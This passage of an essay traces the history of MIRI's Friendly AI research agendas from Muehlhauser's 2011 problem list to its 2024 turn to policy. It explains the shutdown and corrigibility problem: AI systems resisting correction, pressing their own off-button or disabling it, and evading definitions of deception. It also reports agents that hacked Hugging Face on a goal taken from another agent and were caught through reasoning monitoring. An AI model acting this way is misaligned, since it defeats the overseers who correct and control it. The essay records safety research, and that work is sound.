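Around the same time, Muehlhauser suggested publishing part of the agenda. In *Proposal for "Open Problems in Friendly AI"*, he wrote that his list mapped out broad categories of questions but did not explain the technical research agenda. He thought that the institute should keep much of the agenda secret, for the same reasons one might keep secret the DNA of a synthetic supervirus. But some problems were safe to explain, and he gave five examples:

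- a version of Solomonoff induction in a more expressive logic;
- a "non-Cartesian" version, for a reasoner that is part of the world it predicts;
- a way to derive a utility function from psychologically realistic models of human decisions;
- a formal account of value extrapolation, such as one that Paul Christiano, a research associate of the institute, had attempted;
- economic models of self-improving systems.

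Four of the five problems were already on the list in some form, and the December draft had mentioned the non-Cartesian version. Muehlhauser wanted the problems stated more precisely. Under his plan, Yudkowsky, who knew them best, would spend a month writing a series of LessWrong posts about them. Muehlhauser would then organise a team of about ten people to restate the problems in academic form over several months, with Yudkowsky's help where necessary. The institute would publish the result, possibly in a journal. He estimated that this would take two months of Yudkowsky's time, 150 hours of his own, and $40,000 for other contributors. The $40,000 was about 8% of the institute's annual rate of spending in early 2011.

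Several readers welcomed the proposal, but one thought that success would be dangerous. This commenter argued that existing AI systems were safe because they had no goals defined over the real world, so working out how to define such goals would be a step towards disaster. Another reader later asked whether MIRI still censored its research agenda, and whether donors could support an organisation that did not.

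Yudkowsky instead used the proposed title for a series of long papers, each on a single problem. The first was probably his report on the economics of an intelligence explosion. The second, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, is about 20,000 words long and covers the Löbian obstacle and related problems. None of these problems were among the five examples. The paper grew out of Yudkowsky's work with Marcello Herreshoff, and the two refined it at workshops in November 2012 and April 2013.

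One reader was impressed that MIRI was finally publishing technical research. To this reader, it had seemed a year earlier to be stalling and spending its money on popular books and Harry Potter fan fiction, meaning a long novel by Yudkowsky. Another reader doubted that the paper would ever matter, arguing that there might be ten billion equally plausible models of a future AI and that one could just as well study self-improvement by modelling the Chinese economy. Yudkowsky replied that a formal model is useful even if it is wrong, because people can then state exactly what it lacks. Neither this reply nor his comparison with perfect chess settles whether MIRI had picked the best problem to start with.

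In October 2013, more than a year after the proposal, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser discussed MIRI's strategy with Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, and Dario Amodei, then a biophysicist and later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. According to the transcript MIRI (2014) published, Yudkowsky said he still needed to describe "a bunch of open problems" as quickly as possible, maybe in a first draft on Facebook.

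Muehlhauser explained in the same conversation why he had turned from strategy to technical research at the start of 2013. Nobody else seemed likely to do the technical work, and it attracted more capable people and interested academics more. Other groups had taken over much of the work on strategy and rationality. He also expected some strategic insights to come only from trying to build a Friendly AI.

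Karnofsky asked whether MIRI should aim to build its own Friendly AI or produce research for others to use. Yudkowsky had little hope of handing results to an AI project that was about to destroy the world, because he thought designers had to plan for safety from the beginning. Steinhardt disagreed, arguing that the more technical work people did on safety, the later developers could add it. If he was right, publishing the problems could help ordinary AI developers as well as a small team that shared Yudkowsky's concerns.

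### Who used the list?

The evidence of how people used the list consists of a few remarks on LessWrong, and nobody seems to have counted the researchers who chose a problem because of the list. When one user asked whether anyone had drawn up a roadmap to Friendly AI, another replied that Muehlhauser's list was "sort of like a roadmap", although it was more of a list of problems. The first user thought it looked good.

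The most telling case is Benja Fallenstein, who later co-authored MIRI's 2014 technical agenda. In August 2013, Muehlhauser said that Fallenstein had used a reference from the list. He didn't name the reference, but it was most likely a 2011 talk by Yudkowsky, which the list cites on the trouble Löb's theorem causes for decision theories. Fallenstein described that problem while proposing a way to attack it, and in March 2013 Yudkowsky recommended the description to readers of *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*. If the talk was the reference, the list helped a capable researcher find a problem, but the explanation came from the talk.

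Would-be researchers also needed to know what to study. The list did not cover this, but Muehlhauser and Louie Helm later recommended university courses. Muehlhauser explained that most of the open problems were still philosophical, and that the main job was to turn them into mathematics and then solve them. The institute therefore wanted mathematicians more than programmers. The closest field is formal epistemology, which studies knowledge and belief with mathematical tools, but Muehlhauser and Helm found no standard course or textbook in it that they could strongly recommend.

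Muehlhauser's remark about Fallenstein came in a comment on *Engaging First Introductions to AI Risk* (2013), a reading list for newcomers that included his list as further reading. He called his list "embarrassingly inadequate", though he hoped it was better than nothing and said it was still basically the only survey of the problems available. He wanted people who already understood the danger to read it, and feared that it would put newcomers off.

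Asked what was wrong with the post, Muehlhauser said that its tone was too informal and cheeky, and that he had given a few loosely relevant citations for the problems without describing them in detail. This is harsh on a post that one reader had praised for its citations, but the complaint about detail is fair. For instance, on how an AI's goals could survive a change in its model of the world, he had offered little more than a quotation from de Blanc and a remark that de Blanc's ideas needed development. Muehlhauser also said that he had failed to focus attention on the most important problems and had left some of them unexplained, but he did not say which ones.

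## How MIRI's 2014 agenda and its successors replaced the list

In 2014 MIRI replaced the technical half of Muehlhauser's list with an agenda by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, who later became MIRI's executive director. *So You Want to Save the World* now has a note describing the post as "very out-of-date" and directing readers to MIRI's research page.

Muehlhauser had tried to cover everything. Soares and Fallenstein mainly kept problems that passed four tests:

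- People could make progress on the problem now, without knowing how future AI will work (tractable).
- Few others were studying it, and ordinary AI research might not solve it (uncrowded).
- A solution would help people build aligned systems, which reliably pursue beneficial goals, more than it would help them build intelligent systems in general (focused).
- People could not safely leave it to an AI.

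MIRI's 2014 agenda left out program verification, despite calling it crucial, because many researchers were already working on it. The agenda's test about delegation partly answers Muehlhauser's question about which problems people could hand over to an AI. An AI could safely be told to improve computer vision, since almost any goal gives it a reason to see better. But it would be foolish to ask an AI to work out how to prevent deception if it has reasons to deceive its programmers.

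Focus was the hardest test. Soares and Fallenstein conceded that to some people decision theory and logical uncertainty sounded like general AI research, which was also the worry about Muehlhauser's architecture questions in 2012. They replied that developers might well reach smarter-than-human AI without this theory, using methods they didn't quite understand, but would then be unlikely to make it safe. Testing would not be enough. In one experiment, an evolutionary algorithm meant to design an oscillator instead turned the tracks on a circuit board into a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the parts that seemed relevant would never have revealed that solution.

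### What the agenda kept and dropped

The agenda has six topics: realistic world-models, decision theory, logical uncertainty, Vingean reflection, error-tolerant design and value specification. Vingean reflection, named after the writer Vernor Vinge, means reasoning about agents smarter than oneself. Five of the six come from questions on the list.

| Muehlhauser's question (2011) | Topic in the 2014 agenda | The problem as restated |
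|---|---|---|
| Keeping a utility function through ontological shifts | Realistic world-models: ontology identification | Find what a goal refers to inside the agent's model of the world |
| An ideal prior | Realistic world-models: naturalized induction | Predict a world that contains the predictor |
| Timeless decision theory | Decision theory: logical counterfactuals | Work out what would follow if a fixed procedure gave a different output |
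| Reflective decision theory | Vingean reflection | Trust a smarter successor without computing all its actions |
| Logical uncertainty | Logical uncertainty | Give sensible probabilities to unproved statements |
| Value learners | Value specification | Learn goals from data, and notice what the data leave open |

The new versions are more precise. For ontology identification, Soares and Fallenstein imagined scoring an AI by how much diamond exists after it has acted. The programmers define diamond by its atomic structure, but the AI's model of the world is a computer program, and someone has to identify what in that program represents atoms. For value specification, they imagined training an AI on examples of happy people labelled "good" and suffering people labelled "bad". The simplest rule that fits these examples might favour building smiling mechanical dolls. The AI would need to detect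 that its examples never separated people from dolls, and ask whether dolls count.

Normative uncertainty remained as a "philosophical problem", and confinement remained as a brief suggestion for further research. Soares and Fallenstein dropped the question of value in an infinite universe and set aside most of the question of whose values should count. They also left out the strategy questions, except the one about delegation, which they used as a test.

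They did not explain each omission, so their reasons can only be inferred from the four tests. Infinite value probably failed the tractability test. Approximating Bayesian inference, which Muehlhauser had treated as a separate problem, probably failed because so many statisticians and computer scientists were working on it. Strategy did not naturally fit in a technical agenda, and Muehlhauser already thought other groups had taken over much of that work.

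### Corrigibility

Unlike Muehlhauser's list, the 2014 agenda covered error-tolerant design, or how people could correct an AI after making a mistake in its design. Soares and Fallenstein considered such mistakes inevitable. Programmers fix ordinary software by stopping it and editing the code. A capable AI has a reason to prevent this, because an edited version may no longer pursue its present goal. An AI that doesn't resist correction is called corrigible.

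Being unsure of its goal doesn't make a value learner corrigible, because it judges everything by its built-in rule for learning that goal. Suppose the designers of the sandwich drone mistakenly programmed it to treat silence as consent. The drone would learn where you want your sandwich, but it would have no reason to let anyone change the rule about silence. Penalising deception doesn't solve the problem either, because a clever agent could look for ways to mislead people that fall outside the definition of deception.

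Researchers began with a small version, the shutdown problem. The agent should shut down when someone presses a button, but should neither press the button itself nor stop others from pressing it. If a delivery robot expects a score of 10 for continuing to work and 0 for shutting down after a press, it will stop people from pressing the button. If the designers raise the score for shutting down to 20, it will press the button itself.

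Stuart Armstrong's technique of utility indifference adds a correction that makes the two expected scores equal, in this case 10, so the robot gains nothing by causing or preventing a press. Soares and Fallenstein regarded this as only a partial solution. One difficulty is that the robot also gains nothing by keeping the button working, so it would cut the wire to the button if that saved a little power, worth 0.1.

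### Where the strategy questions went

Muehlhauser continued to write lists of strategy questions, including one on "superintelligence strategy" in 2014. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, pointed readers to it after a January 2015 workshop about worlds with several powerful AI systems rather than one dominant one. A researcher could start immediately on many of the suggestions in AI Impacts' *List of multipolar research projects*. One is to find out how often the lead changes hands among software developers, as a guide to whether a single AI project might get far ahead. Another is to study whether AI systems could make more credible promises than people by proving facts about their own source code.

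In *Project guide*, Grace and Muehlhauser gave the kind of detail that Muehlhauser's 2011 list lacked. They took one question, how an AI that outperforms people in every economic role might gain influence over world affairs, and advised on who should study it and where they might publish.

Muehlhauser's work also reached grant applicants through *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, produced in 2015. Its acknowledgements include thanks to Muehlhauser for a list of possible strategy projects and to Soares and MIRI for the technical agenda, so the survey brought the strategy and technical halves of his original programme back together.

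The survey breaks Muehlhauser's question about forecasting into smaller ones that people could research. These include whether most early AI scientists expected success soon (a 1973 poll suggested that only a few did), how well large projects such as the Manhattan Project have kept their secrets, and what has led governments to nationalise a technology. The survey also suggests studying how long mathematicians take to settle conjectures, as evidence about the speed of an intelligence explosion. One analysis had found that about half of the conjectures open at any time are settled within a century.

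A later introduction to the field, *Three areas of research on the superintelligence control problem*, divides the work into technical foresight, strategy and system design. Muehlhauser's separate groups for architectures and goals fit under system design, while forecasting has its own area.

### What the technical problems yielded

Work on the Löbian obstacle, which Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described in 2013, had produced partial solutions in simplified models by the time of the agenda. Fallenstein also found that many of the same difficulties arise in early systems that reason with probabilities, which weakens the usual objection that no real AI would rely on formal proof alone.

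A 2014 result put Löb's theorem to constructive use. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but mutual cooperation is better for both than mutual defection. In *Math for AI safety*, the mathematician Lionel Levine (2026) explains the result with FairBot, a program that can read its opponent's source code and cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots seem to be stuck, because each must first prove that the other will cooperate. Let P be the statement "both FairBots cooperate".

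1. If P has a proof, each FairBot eventually finds the proof it needs and cooperates.
2. So if P is provable, P is true, and the formal system can verify this by examining the two programs.
3. By Löb's theorem, P is provable, so both cooperate.

The reasoning has the same form as the argument that leads an agent to take $5 instead of $10, but here it gives the outcome the designers want. If the formal system proves only true statements about the programs, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no program can exploit it.

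The original FairBot may search for proofs forever. Andrew Critch, who co-wrote the logical induction paper, later showed that two copies still cooperate if they search only proofs up to a certain length, provided the limit is high enough. According to Levine, nobody yet knows how high it has to be in a standard proof system. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) checks the theory for programs with such limits in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. It also settles the open problem of what happens when a program that defects unless it can prove cooperation meets one that cooperates unless it can prove defection.

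### Logical induction

MIRI's best-known result from the agenda concerns logical uncertainty. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a stock market. A share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 40 cents represents a probability of 40%. The reasoner adjusts its prices as new theorems arrive each day.

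The reasoner satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited loss. A strategy is efficient if a computer can work out each day's trades in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.

Suppose a reasoner always prices both a statement and its negation at 40 cents. A trader can buy both for 80 cents and be sure of eventually receiving $1, without knowing what the statement means. A reasoner that meets the criterion can't keep making this mistake. Similarly, it learns to assign about 10% probability to a distant digit of π being 7, if no efficient method can predict the digit. It also learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones, which is a limited form of the trust that the Löbian obstacle makes difficult.

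The researchers also had to deal with statements about the prices themselves, such as "the price of this statement will be below 50 cents today". If traders could all buy below 50 cents and all sell at or above it, no price would be stable. They therefore required each trader's purchases to change gradually with prices, which guarantees a stable price. They gave an algorithm that meets the criterion but did not intend it for practical use.

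The algorithm is extremely slow, and its guarantees apply only in the long run. Someone could change the prices on any finite number of days without breaking the criterion, so the criterion doesn't determine whether a reasoner should give 8,051 a 40% chance of being prime on a particular day. The algorithm also doesn't determine which questions are worth thinking about. It discovers new theories only by brute force, going through every efficient way of detecting patterns.

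Logical induction also leaves the 5-and-10 problem unsolved. In 1993 a mathematician could sensibly discuss what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false. Once the theorem is proved, a logical inductor's probability that it is false falls towards zero, and Garrabrant and colleagues had no guarantee that the inductor's beliefs about what would follow if it were false remain reasonable. An agent that is nearly certain it won't take the $10 faces the same difficulty when it considers what would happen if it did.

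### The other problems in 2025 and 2026

On ontology identification, Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, found conditions under which one agent's concepts can be translated into another's, even if the agents use different internal models to make the same predictions. Roughly, a concept has to account for what different parts of the world have in common, and you must be able to work it out from more than one part. For example, you can measure the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in either half of its container, and once you know it, you can learn almost nothing more about one half by examining the other.

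This is encouraging for de Blanc's example of an agent that has to keep a region at a certain temperature, because its goal may still make sense after it adopts quantum physics. But the theorems apply only to concepts that meet the conditions, at least approximately, and it isn't clear that "a good life" does.

One obstacle to value specification is that people's behaviour does not reveal their goals unless we also know their beliefs. Someone who walks past a bakery may dislike cake or may not know that the shop sells it. Levine notes that, without further assumptions, we cannot recover both goals and beliefs from behaviour alone, even in principle.

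Another part of the problem is that people sometimes state the wrong preference. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) handles this by assigning a probability to such mistakes. It also answers the objection that exact Bayesian updating is too hard to compute, arguing that approximate updating is still better than ignoring uncertainty.

### The 2016 review

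In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker run jointly by GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures, tried to find out how valuable the agenda was. By then MIRI was spending about $1.65 million a year, more than three times as much as in early 2011. It submitted five recent results, four on logical uncertainty and one on how a system can reason about computations like its own.

Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei took part as technical advisers. Open Philanthropy also commissioned seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers. Daniel Dewey, whose summary had introduced Muehlhauser's list, now worked for Open Philanthropy and spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda.

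The reviewers generally found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, except for one paper on the self-reasoning problem. Open Philanthropy compared the total output under review to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The comparison covers only the five results, which MIRI had chosen partly to show the work of newer staff. The most important of them, logical induction, was not reviewed externally because MIRI had not finished writing it up and had asked for confidentiality.

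Open Philanthropy decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years and gave it $500,000 instead. It thought its assessment might be wrong, since few people were qualified to judge the work, and it credited MIRI with drawing early attention to the problem of giving AI the right goals. It also valued having some researchers who approached safety differently from everyone else.

MIRI (2016) replied that the criticisms were reasonable or would take a longer conversation to resolve. But it pointed out that two papers the reviewers had thought unimportant led directly to logical induction. It suggested that if the reviewers could not see the papers' value, either MIRI had explained them badly or their importance was hard to judge from the papers alone.

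In 2017 Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, mainly because an outstanding machine-learning researcher, whom it did not name, had reviewed logical induction very positively. It had also made other grants in the field by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like a strong endorsement. Most of its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical, but it now had better grounds for thinking that MIRI's research had some chance of being extremely valuable. One expert's favourable review is reasonable evidence for a grant made on that chance, but not for the agenda as a whole.

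The advisers had agreed most strongly that the agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, produced transformative AI within 20 years, by 2036. As of 2026, that condition looks likely to be met. Levine reports that by May 2026 AI systems could complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person around sixteen hours. In July, hundreds of AI agents set out to hack the website Hugging Face, a goal they had taken from another agent rather than a human.

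Investigators reconstructed the attack from the text the agents had written while reasoning. Levine writes that current safety practice depends on monitoring such text, which has little to do with Löb's theorem or logical induction. So far the advisers have been right about what would be useful in practice, but that doesn't refute Soares and Fallenstein's warning that developers who skip the theory may be unable to align the systems they build. The attack was also the kind of unplanned behaviour that the circuit-board radio was meant to illustrate.

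### MIRI's plans after 2016

MIRI had already started to adapt to deep learning. In May 2016 it announced a second agenda, alongside the first, on making systems descended from current machine learning safe. By 2018 it had moved on to new directions, and Soares announced that MIRI would keep most new results private by default. Muehlhauser and Wei Dai had debated this kind of secrecy in 2012. At the end of 2020, MIRI reported that the new work had largely failed, in that neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as the main focus.

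At the start of 2024 MIRI put policy and communication ahead of technical research. Its leaders thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time and that governments needed to stop the race to build smarter-than-human AI. The agent foundations researchers left that year to continue their work elsewhere. Yudkowsky and Soares argued for a halt in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their 2025 book for the general public. By September 2026, according to Levine, a member of the British Parliament had introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, and American legislators had announced another.

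MIRI's remaining research was largely about how such a halt could work. In May 2025 its technical governance team published its own agenda, which included questions about how countries could agree to stop and check that others had done so. In 2011 Muehlhauser had asked how to reduce the risk of an arms race, a question that Soares and Fallenstein later left out.
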